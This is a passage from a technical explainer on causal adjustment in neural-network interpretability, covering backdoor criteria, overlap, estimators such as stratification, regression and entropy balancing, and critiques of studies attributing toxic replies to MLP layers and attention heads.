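Shpitser and colleagues give a complete version of the criterion, which allows such sets. Z may contain descendants of X, but it may not contain any other variable on a directed path from X to Y, or any descendant of such a variable. Z must also block every path between X and Y except the directed paths from X to Y. These include backdoor paths and also some paths that begin with an arrow out of X. For example, if K had another cause that also affected Y, holding K fixed would open a path of the second kind.

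Their version is complete because, for any set that fails it, adjusting for that set gives a wrong answer in some model with the same graph, though it may give the right one in others. If we change the small network so that H = C + 1.5D, adjusting for S alone gives exactly 0.4, even though all four backdoor paths are open, because the errors along them happen to cancel. We could discover this only if we already knew the weights, so it doesn't help us choose which neurons to adjust for.

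In practice we can use the simpler backdoor criterion. Shpitser and colleagues prove that if a set of neurons is valid to adjust for in every model with a given graph, removing all of X's descendants from it leaves a set that satisfies the backdoor criterion. Adjusting for a descendant such as K can also harm the estimate by reducing the variation left in X. If K were 2X, holding K fixed would leave no variation in X.

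### Why the parents of X are a bad choice in a network

Textbooks often suggest adjusting for all the parents of X. Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2019) note in *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment in causal linear models* that this set is easy to find and always satisfies the backdoor criterion. Every backdoor path goes from X to one of its parents, then leaves that parent along another arrow. The parent may be a chain or a fork on the path, but it cannot be a collider, because one of its arrows points to X. Holding it fixed therefore closes the path. A parent of X also cannot be a descendant of X, since the graph has no cycles.

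This works in medicine or economics because the recorded parents never determine X completely. Two patients with the same age, symptoms and doctor may still get different treatments, and comparing their outcomes gives information about the treatment's effect. A neuron's parents and weights determine its activation exactly, so holding all the parents fixed leaves no variation to compare and always fails in the same way as holding A and C fixed.

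Shpitser and colleagues show that if any valid set exists, we may adjust for all the ancestors of X and Y except those on the directed paths between them. This broader recommendation fails for the same reason, because the ancestors of X include its parents.

Adjusting for only some of X's parents may help. C alone works in the small network because every path from A to Y goes through X or C, except one that is closed at S. But in an ordinary layer, each parent of X also feeds the other neurons in X's layer. If we leave a parent P out of Z, the path X ← P → N → … → Y stays open unless we block it further along, such as at N.

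### Adjusting for the rest of X's layer

Suppose each neuron in a feedforward network takes input only from the layer just before it, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume. Let X be a neuron in layer k and Y a neuron in a later layer. Adjusting for Z, the set of all other neurons in layer k, is then enough, because it blocks the backdoor paths from X where they pass through layer k on the way to Y.

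No member of Z is a descendant of X, because every arrow out of X leads to a later layer, and no arrow leads back.

We can show that Z blocks every backdoor path by dividing the graph into an early part, which contains layers 1 to k and all the causes of the data, and a late part, which contains every layer after k. Only layer k feeds layer k + 1, so every arrow between the two parts runs from a neuron in layer k to one in layer k + 1.

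A backdoor path starts at X and steps backwards, so its second node is in the early part. It ends at Y, in the late part, so it must cross from the early part to the late part at least once. Let N be the neuron in layer k from which it makes its last crossing. N is not X, because the path has already left X in the other direction and cannot return to it, so N is in Z. The path leaves N along an outgoing arrow, so N is not a collider, and holding N fixed closes the path. The path stays closed even if other members of Z are colliders on it, because one closed node is enough.

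The proof holds only if Y is a neuron, because a backdoor path to a label such as L can run through the causes of the data without passing through layer k.

Adjusting for the other neurons in layer k does not guarantee overlap, which requires that X can still vary when their values are fixed. In a linear network, those neurons determine X if the whole previous layer can be recovered from their values. This usually happens when layer k is wider than the layer before it. A nonlinear activation function may discard enough information that X can still vary, but checking this requires recorded activations.

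Skip connections break the proof, because an arrow can then run from a layer before k to a layer after k. In the small network, X's layer contains H and S as well, and {H, S} happens to be valid. F skips over the layer on its way to M, but no backdoor path can use that arrow. Now let C feed Y directly with a weight of 0.5, so that

Y = 0.4X + F + H + 0.5C.

The effect of X is still 0.4. But A, C and D are the only inputs to X, H and S, and we can solve for C = (X + H − S)/2. Substituting this for C gives a slope of 0.65 when we adjust for H and S. The extra 0.25 comes from the path X ← C → Y, which bypasses the layer.

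If we add C to the set, {C, H, S} determines X completely because X = S − H + 2C, even though the set contains only one of X's two parents. Dropping S solves this problem, since {C, H} blocks every backdoor path and leaves X free to vary with A. Adjusting for {C, H} gives 0.4.

### The residual stream

A transformer has the same difficulty on a much larger scale, and dropping one neuron does not solve it. The residual stream that feeds a neuron X in an MLP block also feeds every later block, so adjusting for the other neurons in X's layer cannot block all the backdoor paths. We would also have to hold the stream fixed, but the stream that enters the block determines X, so X could not vary.

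Holding only part of the stream fixed still leaves X confounded. If we ignore the rescaling step, X depends on the stream through a single weighted sum of its coordinates. If we hold fixed everything in the stream that is unrelated to this sum, X can vary only when the sum varies, and later blocks also receive the sum directly from the stream. This resembles adjusting for A in the small network, where all the remaining variation in X came from the confounder.

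We can't find a better blocking point in later layers either. At X's own token position, nearly everything in those layers is a descendant of X. Adjusting for the stream just after the MLP block, with X's contribution subtracted, often fails too. This vector does not descend from X, and together with the corresponding streams at other positions it would block the backdoor paths. But it has as many coordinates as the stream that entered the block, and the network adds no noise in between, so it will often determine that stream and therefore X.

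For a typical MLP neuron X, adjusting for a valid set is likely to leave little or no variation in X. A researcher can adjust for a smaller set and accept some remaining confounding, or intervene on X instead.

### Choosing the most precise set

Where several valid sets leave X free to vary, they all give the right answer with unlimited data, but some need far more data than others. Henckel and colleagues prove that in a linear causal model, the sampling variance of the estimated effect, multiplied by the number of observations n, approaches

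Var(Y | X, Z) / Var(X | Z).

The numerator is the variance in Y that X and Z don't explain. The denominator is the variance in X that remains when we hold Z fixed. A good adjustment set therefore predicts Y well and X poorly.

| Neurons in Z | Var(Y given X, Z) | Var(X given Z) | Sampling variance × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 2.67 |
| C, H | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| H | 1 | 1.875 | 0.53 |
| F, H | 0 | 1.875 | 0 |

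With C fixed, D and F contribute 2 to the variance of Y, and X varies only through the part of A that C does not predict, which has variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. With H fixed, F is the only remaining source of noise in Y. X also retains more of its variance, which falls from 3 to 3 − 1.5²/2 = 1.875, because H predicts X less well than C does. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is about 0.016 when adjusting for C and 0.007 when adjusting for H. Adjusting for C would take five times as many inputs to reach the same precision as adjusting for H.

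The middle row illustrates two general results about linear estimates, which hold when the adjustment set is valid before and after the change. Adding a parent of Y to the set never makes the estimate less precise. Here, adding H to C cuts the variance from 2.67 to 1.33. Removing a parent of X never makes the estimate less precise either, and removing C next cuts the variance from 1.33 to 0.53.

Adjusting for the parents of X can make the estimated effect less precise, even in ordinary noisy data. Henckel and colleagues drew six random sets of weights and noise levels for a graph in which X had two parents but only one needed adjustment. Adjusting for both parents gave a variance 1.5 to 5.7 times as large as the best adjustment set did.

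The graph alone cannot rank every pair of valid sets. In the same experiment, adjusting for both parents of X plus another parent of Y beat adjusting for just the necessary parent in one case, 1.44 against 3.49, and lost in another, 0.39 against 0.26. But the graph is always enough to pick the winner overall. The rule is:

1. List every variable on a directed path from X to Y, including Y but not X.
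2. Collect all the parents of these variables.
3. Remove X, the variables on the list, and all descendants of the variables on the list.

In the small network, M and Y are on the list. Their parents are X, F, M and H, and removing X and M leaves {F, H}. If every variable is recorded and Y descends from X, a set chosen this way is valid whenever any valid set exists, and no other valid set gives an estimate with smaller variance in a linear model. Henckel and colleagues also report that Rotnitzky and Smucler (2020) extended the result to a broad class of methods that do not assume linearity.

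We can also start from a larger valid set and prune it. We remove any member that is independent of Y given X and the other members, and repeat until no such member remains. The order of removal doesn't change the result. Starting from {C, F, H}, we remove C and end with {F, H} again.

The zero in the table occurs only in noise-free systems. Y equals 0.4X + H + F exactly, so regressing Y on X, H and F recovers 0.4 from a handful of inputs. The theorem assumes that the variables have a joint probability density, which the activations of a noise-free network lack, but the calculation here is simple enough to verify directly. In a plain layered linear network with no zero weights, the rule selects the other neurons in X's layer, the same set as in the proof above. Together with X they determine Y, so the estimate is exact if X still varies when they are held fixed. Nonlinear networks are harder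 because we first have to learn the function that gives Y from X and Z.

### When X is an input neuron and Y an output neuron

Much existing work on causal effects in neural networks concerns how an input affects an output. If a shared cause such as U links the inputs but no input causes another, all the other input neurons form a valid adjustment set. This follows from the same-layer proof with k = 1, and it holds even with skip connections because there is no earlier layer for an arrow to skip from.

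In the small network, take the effect of the input neuron A on Y. Writing Y in terms of the inputs gives

Y = 0.4A + 1.4C + D + F.

The effect of A is 0.4, but the unadjusted slope is 0.4 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.1 because C tends to be high when A is high. Adjusting for C, D and F gives a slope of 0.4.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from the intervention and arrive at the same adjustment. They prove that setting one input neuron to a fixed value leaves the joint distribution of the others unchanged. The intervention cuts the arrow from the shared cause, and any path through the output is closed because the output is a collider. To find E[Y | do(xᵢ = α)], we can therefore set input i to α, leave the other inputs as they occur in the data, and average the network's output. This is the adjustment formula with the other inputs as Z.

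Inputs are rarely just 0 or 1, so the paper defines the average causal effect at a value α as

E[Y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline,

where the baseline is the average of E[Y | do(xᵢ = α)] over all values of α in the input's range, each equally likely. If A ranges from −2 to 2, the baseline is 0 and the average causal effect at 2 is 0.8. If we take the range to be 0 to 4, the baseline is 0.8 and the effect at 2 is 0. The difference between the effects at any two values does not depend on this choice, so it is safer to interpret than the effect at a single value.

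Averaging over the whole dataset for every input and every α is slow, so they approximate the network near the average input with a second-order Taylor expansion. This gives

E[Y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) Σ).

Here f is the network's output as a function of its inputs, and ∇²f is the matrix of its second derivatives. The vector μ contains α for input i and the recorded mean for every other input. Σ is the recorded covariance matrix of the inputs, with the row and column for input i set to zero because that input no longer varies. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

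The second term matters when other inputs interact. Suppose the output were V × A × C, where V is the input under study and A and C are as before. Putting the means of A and C into the formula gives f(μ) = 0. But A and C have covariance 0.5, so the true average is 0.5α, which is exactly the amount the second term adds.

The approximation assumes a smooth network, but many networks use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, P) for a weighted sum P. This function is made of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the correction term vanishes. If P has mean −1 and variance 1, a ReLU neuron outputs 0.083 on average, but the approximation gives 0. The approximation may also be poor for images, because the expansion is centred on the average of all the training images, which may not look like any of them.

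A shortcut that avoids computing the whole matrix of second derivatives cut each calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04 on a network with four hidden layers trained on handwritten digits. But the method requires access to f, so it is a fast approximation to intervening. Someone with only recordings would have to estimate E[Y | x, z] from inputs that occurred.

### When inputs cause one another

*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that inputs do not affect one another. One example is a network that predicts body mass index from several facts about a person, including how many dogs they own and how many miles they run each week. Owning a dog may lead someone to run or walk more, so the first input can affect the second.

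An input can have a direct effect and a total effect, and these differ when it also acts through another input. Suppose that in the small network U does not exist, and A instead causes C through C = 0.5A plus independent noise of variance 0.75. The variances and the covariance are the same as before, so the recordings look identical. If we hold C fixed, raising A by 1 still raises Y by 0.4, but this is now only the direct effect. If we let C respond, it rises by 0.5 and adds 0.7 to Y, for a total effect of 1.1. The unadjusted slope of 1.1 is therefore the correct total effect when A causes C, although it was wrong when U caused the correlation.

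Kancheti and colleagues distinguish three quantities:

- The controlled direct effect changes one input while holding all the others at chosen values. Averaged over the values in the data, it is the same calculation that Chattopadhyay and colleagues use.
- The natural direct effect holds the inputs that respond to X at the values they would have had under a baseline value of X.
- The total effect lets those inputs respond.

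Estimating the averaged controlled direct effect requires overlap, but it does not require assuming that there are no unrecorded common causes, because the network computes its output only from inputs we can record. Estimating the other two quantities requires a causal graph of the inputs, equations for how the intermediate inputs respond, and no unrecorded common causes of X and those inputs. We cannot get this information from the network's architecture, because it concerns the world that produced the data.

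A result about direct effects may not hold for total effects. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend, Kancheti and colleagues trained a network so that race had almost no direct effect on its predictions. Accuracy fell only from 67.90 to 67.09 per cent. Race could still have a total effect through other inputs that it influences.

In an ordinary network, overwriting A cannot change C, because both are inputs. The total effect therefore describes what would happen if someone changed the world and then ran the network on the new data. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) adds trained connections between the input neurons, so that overwriting one can change others. In the paper's example, socioeconomic status affects education and job role, and all three affect income. With connections from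 status to the other two, overwriting status changes them as well, so we can compute the indirect effect from the network. To estimate an effect, the method passes the forced value through these connections, then uses the resulting means and covariances in the same second-order approximation.

In a linear network, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but this can fail when inputs interact. Suppose Y = X × W and W = X. Raising X from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1 on Y. The direct effect is 0 because it is measured with W held at 0, and the indirect effect is 0 because it is measured with X held at 0.

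On a synthetic dataset with known equations, Reddy and colleagues' method had an average error of 0.06, against 0.08 for the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. The gain was largest for an input that affected the outcome only through other inputs, where the error fell from 0.09 to 0.04. Their results on real data are harder to interpret. For a dataset on car fuel consumption, they drew the causal graph themselves and checked its arrows by asking GPT-3.5, a language model, so the "true" effects depend on an unconfirmed graph. They also assume that the inputs have no unrecorded common cause, which rules out U in the original version of the small network. If U were present and we added a connection from A to C anyway, the augmented network would give a total effect of 1.1 for A instead of the correct 0.4.

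## Estimating the adjusted effect from recorded activations

The adjustment formula uses exact probabilities, but a researcher has only a finite table of activations, with a row for each text or image and a column for each neuron. To estimate the effect of X on Y from this table, researchers commonly stratify the inputs by Z, regress Y on X and Z, or reweight the inputs so that X no longer depends on Z. All three methods give the same answer with unlimited data, correct models and good overlap. On real activations they can disagree, mostly because Z often comes close to determining X.

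### Stratifying the inputs

Let X and Y be two neurons in a language model, and record only whether each one fires on a text. A topic T, such as politics, is present in half the texts. X fires in 80 per cent of texts with T and 20 per cent of texts without it. Suppose T is the only common cause of X and Y. In 10,000 texts we would expect these counts:

| Texts | Number | Y fires in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
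| T present, X fires | 4,000 | 2,800 | 0.7 |
| T present, X silent | 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 |
| T absent, X fires | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 |
| T absent, X silent | 4,000 | 800 | 0.2 |

Y fires in 3,100 of the 5,000 texts where X fires (0.62) and in 1,400 of the 5,000 where X does not (0.28). The raw difference, before adjusting for topic, is 0.34.

To adjust, we compare texts within each topic group and weight the groups by their share of all texts, which is one half each:

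- X on: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50
- X off: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

The adjusted difference is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.012. The other 0.24 of the unadjusted difference is omitted-variable bias. The topic raises Y's chance of firing by 0.4 when X is fixed, and it is present in 80 per cent of texts where X fires and 20 per cent of the rest. The bias is therefore 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24.

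Although the network is deterministic, X fires in some texts on the topic and not in others, because T is a coarse description and texts on the same topic differ in many other ways. This variation gives us overlap, but it may also contain further common causes. If particular political words drive both neurons, adjusting for "politics" removes only part of the confounding.

Stratification works well when Z is a small number of categories, such as the topic, the language or the current token. It assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship, and empty groups are easy to see. If Z is continuous, as activations are, we have to cut it into bins, and some confounding remains inside each bin. In the small linear network, where the true effect is 0.4 and the raw slope is 0.9, splitting C at zero and averaging the two slopes gives 0.75. Ten equally full bins give 0.46, and most of the remaining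 error comes from the two outermost bins, where C still varies widely. Finer bins would help, but the number of groups grows quickly when Z includes several neurons. Ten bins for each of six neurons make a million groups, most of which would be empty in a dataset of 10,000 inputs.

### Regressing Y on X and Z

Regression avoids bins by assuming a shape for the relationship. In the topic example the relationship is exactly linear: Y's chance of firing is 0.2 + 0.1X + 0.4T. A linear regression of Y on X and T therefore also gives 0.10 for the effect of X.

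The same coefficient can be found in two steps, which show where the information comes from. We predict X from Z, predict Y from Z, and regress what is left of Y on what is left of X. In the small network with Z = {H}, the best prediction of X is 0.75H and the best prediction of Y is 1.3H. The remainders are X − 0.75H and

Y − 1.3H = 0.4(X − 0.75H) + F.

Only the part of X that Z does not predict contributes to the estimate. F is unrelated to that part, so the slope is 0.4.

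A regression with a single coefficient for X can misestimate the average effect when the effect differs between groups. Suppose half the texts contain T, and X fires in 50 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. If X raises Y's chance of firing by 0.3 in texts with T and has no effect in the others, the average effect is 0.15. The regression gives 0.22 because least squares gives more weight to groups where X varies more. Adding the product X × T to the regression, then averaging the difference between its predictions with X firing and not firing over all texts, gives 0.15.

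### Why a nonlinear network has no single slope

In a nonlinear network, the effect of raising X by 1 depends on where X starts, how far we move it and what the other neurons are doing. Suppose Y = max(0, X − 8), and X is 0 on 90 per cent of texts and 10 on the rest, as a rarely active neuron might be. There is no confounding here, but several numbers could claim to be the slope:

- A regression of Y on X gives 0.2, since Y rises by 2 as X goes from 0 to 10.
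- A tiny increase in X on every text raises Y by an average of 0.1 per unit, because only the texts at 10 respond.
- Moving X from 0 to 4 has no effect at all.

We therefore need to say which change in X we mean. One choice is the whole curve of E[Y | do(X = x)] against x, known as a dose-response curve. Xu and Gretton (2022), in *A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment*, estimate it with neural networks. For backdoor adjustment, their method comes down to two steps:

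1. Fit a function g(x, z) that predicts Y from X and Z.
2. For each value x of interest, replace every input's X with x, leave its Z as recorded, and average the predictions of g.

The other common choice is the average gradient, which is how fast Y changes as X changes slightly, averaged over inputs. It describes only small changes in X, while the dose-response curve also covers large ones. In a linear network, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the average gradient. Even in a nonlinear network, a regression slope equals the average gradient if the activations are normally distributed and the regression includes every variable that matters, but sparse activations are far from normal.

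Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared regression slopes with gradients in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They grouped prompts with the same task, answer and length. Within each group, they regressed the log-probability of the answer on one sparse autoencoder feature at a time, using its score at the last token. They then computed the true average gradient in the feature's direction. The median gradient was 2.8 to 4.6 per cent as large as the regression slope, depending on the model.

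The gap splits exactly into a part due to curvature and a part due to omitted variables, each typically around half the size of the coefficient or more. A better adjustment set could reduce the omitted-variable part, but the curvature part would remain in any straight-line regression, so we would also have to fit a curve. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so individual slopes are noisy, but the team's checks for sampling noise supported the same overall conclusion.

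### Reweighting the inputs

The third estimator leaves Y alone and changes how much each input counts. We give each input the weight

w = P(x) / P(x | z),

so inputs whose X is unusual for their Z count for more. In the topic example, a text with T where X fires gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and a text with T where X is silent gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Without T the two weights swap. The four groups in the table then each count as 2,500 texts, so the topic is equally common whether X fires or not. Comparing weighted averages of Y gives 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10.

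The weights depend only on X and Z, so we can screen downstream neurons with one set of weights, as long as Z is a valid adjustment set for each of them. We also don't need a model of how Y responds, only a good model of how X depends on Z.

For continuous activations, the weight is a ratio of probability densities, f(x) / f(x | z), and can be very large. In the small network with Z = {H}, an input with H = 3 and X = −3 gets a weight of about 270. When X and Z follow a joint normal distribution, the variance of the weights is infinite if Z explains more than a quarter of the variance of X. H explains 37.5 per cent, so a few inputs would dominate the weighted estimate even in a large dataset. Regression on the same recordings has a standard error of only 0.007 with 10,000 inputs, but this precision depends on assuming a linear relationship, which lets it use common inputs to predict rare ones.

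Entropy balancing limits extreme weights by finding the most even set that removes the correlation between X and Z, without first estimating densities. In the topic example, it gives the same weights as before, 0.625 and 2.5. With many variables, exact balance may be impossible, so researchers often add a penalty that allows approximate balance. A larger penalty makes the weights more equal and brings the estimate closer to the unadjusted one.

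Double machine learning combines regression and reweighting. It fits one model that predicts X from Z and another that predicts Y, then uses both to estimate the effect so that small errors in either model change the result little. Both models can be flexible, but X must still vary once Z is fixed.

### Measuring overlap

The simplest check on overlap is the share of X's variance that remains after predicting X from Z. In the small network this share is 62.5 per cent for Z = {H}, 25 per cent for {C} and zero for {A, C}. It is zero for {A, C} because that set contains both parents of X, and a neuron's parents always determine its value.

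A linear prediction can miss this problem. If X = C² and C is symmetric around zero, a straight line in C explains none of X's variance, but fixing C fixes X completely. We should use a flexible model and measure how well it predicts X on inputs it was not trained on. Even then, a large share of unexplained variance is weaker evidence in a network than in medicine because all the randomness in a network comes from its input, as Asiaee (2026) sets out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. If Z determines X in a complicated way, the variance may be unexplained only because the model failed to learn the rule. A very small remainder may be rounding error from storing the activations at low precision.

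Extreme weights are another warning. We can look at the largest weights and at the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted inputs that would give the same precision. In the topic example, 10,000 texts have an effective sample size of 6,400. If X fired in 99 per cent of texts with T and 1 per cent without, the rare texts would have weights of 50 and the effective sample size would fall to 396.

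We should estimate the standard error by resampling whole texts rather than individual tokens. Activations at different positions in one text are related, so a million token positions from 10,000 texts do not provide a million independent observations.

Guo and colleagues prove a result that explains why more computation cannot make up for missing overlap. If the recordings never vary in some direction of activation space, we can add a term that depends only on that direction to the network's output without changing any recorded value. The effect of pushing the activations in that direction could then be any number. The regression on A and C in the small network had the same problem, since it fitted equally well with any coefficient for X. In the groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues studied, almost all of a typical steering edit lay in directions in which the recordings did not vary.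 This is partly because eleven prompts can span at most ten of the thousands of directions, so a larger dataset would do better. Someone with the weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient directly.

### What to do when overlap is poor

We can first look for a smaller valid set. In the small network, we can drop C from {C, H}, which leaves more variation in X and introduces no bias. However, the smaller set relies more on the graph being correct. H alone blocks every backdoor path only if C has no other route to Y, so if the graph wrongly omits an arrow C → Y, {H} is invalid but {C, H} is still valid.

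Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, show how the choice can make an estimate less accurate. They study real-world effects, such as whether the device people read an article on affects sharing, when the text contains the confounders. They took real texts with known topic labels, made up a treatment and an outcome that depended on the labels, and set the true effect to 2. The estimators were given the texts but not the labels. A sparse autoencoder turned each text into 128 features, of which 32 were active.

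They then stratified on binned features and discarded groups that did not contain both treated and untreated texts. They also tried a smaller set of features, chosen by adding features until the remaining ones no longer helped predict the treatment.

| Unrecorded topic labels | Treated texts kept, all features | Treated texts kept, selected features | Intervals containing the true effect, all features | Intervals containing the true effect, selected features |
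|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers or not | 0.29% | 15.25% | 91% | 65% |
| Religion or not | 0.40% | 81.56% | 92% | 70% |
| Computers, religion or other | 0.30% | 4.77% | 95% | 77% |
| Five overlapping topics in EU law | 0.25% | 0.42% | 92% | 91% |

Using all the features left almost no texts to compare. Selecting features usually kept more texts, but in the first three cases the confidence intervals then failed to include the true effect far more often. For the religion label, the average bias also rose from 0.006 to 0.039, compared with 0.087 with no adjustment. The selection method keeps the features that best predict the treatment, and these reduce overlap the most.

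Double machine learning used every text, but its bias on the EU law data was about 0.13, compared with 0.03 for stratification on the same features. The model for the outcome had failed to converge, and the team suspects that some combinations of topics had too few treated or untreated texts. None of the confidence intervals from double machine learning contained the true effect in any setting. Because the intervals were narrow, someone who saw only the final output could mistake the biased estimate for an accurate one.

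Another assumption is that the features contain everything relevant. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions of interpretability research, calls this feature completeness and lists it among the assumptions behind causal claims that use sparse autoencoders.

The other remedy is to estimate the effect over a narrower range of inputs or activations. If X always fires on legal texts, we can drop those texts and estimate its effect on the rest. We can also compare only the values of x that occur with each z, or estimate the effect only for inputs on which X fired. For the last option, we need similar inputs on which X was silent, but we don't need a match for every silent input. Each restriction improves the comparison, but we no longer estimate the average effect over all inputs. If X had a large effect on legal texts and none elsewhere, an estimate that excluded legal texts would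 miss it.

Capping extreme weights is a less explicit way to narrow the question. It makes the estimate more stable, but the topic groups no longer balance exactly, so some confounding returns. We can also adjust for a smaller set of variables that leaves a backdoor path open, but the result is then an association with only some of the confounding removed.

### Adjusting for topic in Bloomz and Phi-3-mini

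In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) tried to control for conversation topic when searching for the parts of a language model responsible for toxic replies. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language, so a search for components associated with toxicity could pick out components that respond only to politics.

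The causal graph contains four variables: the topic, the prompt, the activations of one MLP layer, and whether the reply is toxic. The topic directly affects both the prompt and toxicity. The prompt affects toxicity through the MLP layer and through the rest of the model. The goal was to estimate the indirect effect, which is how much toxicity would change if the layer had the activations it would have on a different prompt while everything else stayed the same.

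They estimated this without overwriting any activations:

1. They had Bloomz, with 1.7 billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, complete prompts from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-4 labelled 7.5 per cent of the Bloomz replies and 5.2 per cent of the Phi-3-mini replies as toxic.
2. They converted each prompt to a vector of 768 numbers with RoBERTa, an older language model, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the prompts into three topics.
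3. They recorded the activations of all 25 MLP layers in Bloomz and all 33 in Phi-3-mini, and reduced both the prompt vectors and the activations to 25 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most.
4. They used entropy balancing to find weights that removed the correlation between prompts and topics, and a second set that did the same for prompts and topics together with a layer's activations.
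5. For each toxic reply, they compared the original prompt with 200 randomly chosen others. The ratio of weights estimates how plausible the layer's activations would be under each other prompt. They limited the top and bottom 5 per cent of the resulting values and averaged them.

The estimated contribution to toxicity was spread over more layers when the calculation adjusted for the topic than when it didn't, especially in Bloomz. If the adjusted estimate is right, switching off a few components would be a less promising way to prevent toxic replies than it seems.

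There are good reasons to doubt it, starting with how weak the confounding is. The three clusters had toxicity rates of 8.7, 6.6 and 7.5 per cent in Bloomz and 5.9, 4.8 and 5.0 per cent in Phi-3-mini. If the clusters were equally large, the topic would explain only about 0.1 per cent of the variance in whether a Bloomz reply was toxic. In the worked example above, by contrast, Y fires in 68 per cent of texts with the topic and 22 per cent of texts without it. A confounder as weak as the one in Bloomz could distort some small effects, but adding more variables to an unstable set of weights could also visibly change the overall pattern. Three clusters may also be too coarse to capture the topics that matter.

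Overlap is also a serious difficulty, because the method needs every prompt to have some chance of occurring with every combination of topic and activations. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may fail because the prompt determines the activations. Reducing everything to 25 components improves the weights by making different prompts look more alike, but the discarded components may contain part of the confounding or the effect.

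The topic also creates an overlap problem. The clusters come from the prompts' own vectors, so each prompt can occur with only one topic. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a text representation meant to capture confounders also encodes the treatment. It proposes masking the parts of the text that reveal the treatment before adjusting. That would not help here, because the prompt is itself the treatment and masking it would change what is being studied.

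The arrow from topic to toxicity also needs a defence. The network determines how toxic a reply is, apart from GPT-4's labelling and any randomness in choosing words. The topic can affect the reply only through the prompt, so if we represent the prompt completely, there should be no direct arrow and no backdoor path between prompt and reply. It is a weak defence of the arrow to say that the topic supplies details of the prompt that the 25 components leave out, because the topic labels come from the same vectors and can add little. The 25 components also leave out much of what happens in earlier layers, which influence both the MLP layer under study and the reply. The graph has no variable for these layers, although they seem a more likely source of confounding than a three-way topic label.

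Masking the components that Fotouhi and colleagues identified is an intervention that could have settled some of this, but they left it to future work. The paper shows that adding a topic label can change an attribution, but not that the adjusted attribution is closer to the truth.

### Scoring attention heads in CausalDetox

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) addresses the same behaviour. It scores every attention head in a model from recorded activations, then runs the missing kind of test by intervening on the heads with the highest scores. The score is based on the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the chance that an outcome would occur if a feature were present and would not occur if it were absent. Computing that probability exactly would require seeing both cases for the same input, so the method estimates a lower bound from the recordings.

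One approach assumes that attention heads vary together because of shared properties of the prompt, such as its topic and style. To estimate this common cause, a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, is trained on the heads' activations, and its 32-number summary is used as the confounder. A linear regression then predicts a toxicity label from one head's output and the summary.

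For each input, let b be the head's contribution to the prediction and k the confounder's contribution, both measured from their averages. Apart from a constant factor, the score is the sum over inputs of

b² + 2bk.

The coefficients in b come from a regression that adjusts for the confounder, but the term 2bk brings the association between head and confounder back into the score. For X in the small network, with C as the confounder, b = 0.4X and k = C, so b² averages 0.48 and 2bk averages 1.2. The score is 1.68, and about 70 per cent of it comes from confounding. A neuron with the same effect and variance but no correlation with C would score 0.48. A head with no adjusted effect still scores zero, but among the others the score is higher for those that move with the confounder.

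The inferred confounder should capture common causes that affect many heads, but it may miss one that affects only a single head and the outcome. The autoencoder also takes in the head under study and the heads after it, so the inferred confounder can depend on X and its descendants, and adjusting for it would then violate the backdoor criterion. The toxicity labels used for scoring appear to belong to the sentences the model reads. If so, no head can change them, and the true effect on that outcome would be zero.

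Wang and colleagues do not claim to have fully identified causal effects inside the model. They say the selected heads may differ from the true mechanism if the autoencoder misses a confounder. They present the score as a principled way to choose heads and rely on interventions to support it.

The paper's main test steers the chosen heads by shifting their outputs away from the direction associated with toxicity. The comparison method steers the heads whose activations best predict the toxicity label. Choosing heads by the causal score gave lower average toxicity in all twelve combinations of four models (with 7 or 8 billion parameters) and three datasets, though several differences were small compared with the reported variation. For Llama 3 8B on the ToxiGen dataset, toxicity fell from 0.250 to 0.208 with the comparison method and to 0.183 with the causal score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

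Steering adds a direction that researchers have computed from toxic and non-toxic examples, so it can reduce toxicity through heads that did not cause it. Switching the heads off is a more direct test. Wang and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B on ToxiGen, without any steering:

| Heads switched off | Toxicity, ranked by causal score | Toxicity, ranked by prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
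| 6 | 0.233 | 0.244 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 0.258 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 0.237 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 0.239 |

Removing the heads with the highest causal scores reduced toxicity steadily, by 16 per cent in total. Removing the most predictive heads had a smaller and less regular effect, and damaged the model's ability to predict text much more. In a separate steering experiment with the same number of heads, toxicity fell to 0.173 for the heads with the highest causal scores, 0.204 for the predictive heads and 0.245 for random heads.

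These results support the
claim that the selected heads contribute to toxic replies in that model. They provide much less support for the adjustment, because no comparison removes only the inferred confounder from the score. The improvement might come from ranking heads by the size of their contribution instead of by prediction accuracy. The evidence from a larger model, Vicuna-13B, was also weak. Toxicity started at 0.213 and ranged from 0.204 to 0.215 across four steering settings, so the best setting reduced it by about 4 per cent and the worst slightly increased it.

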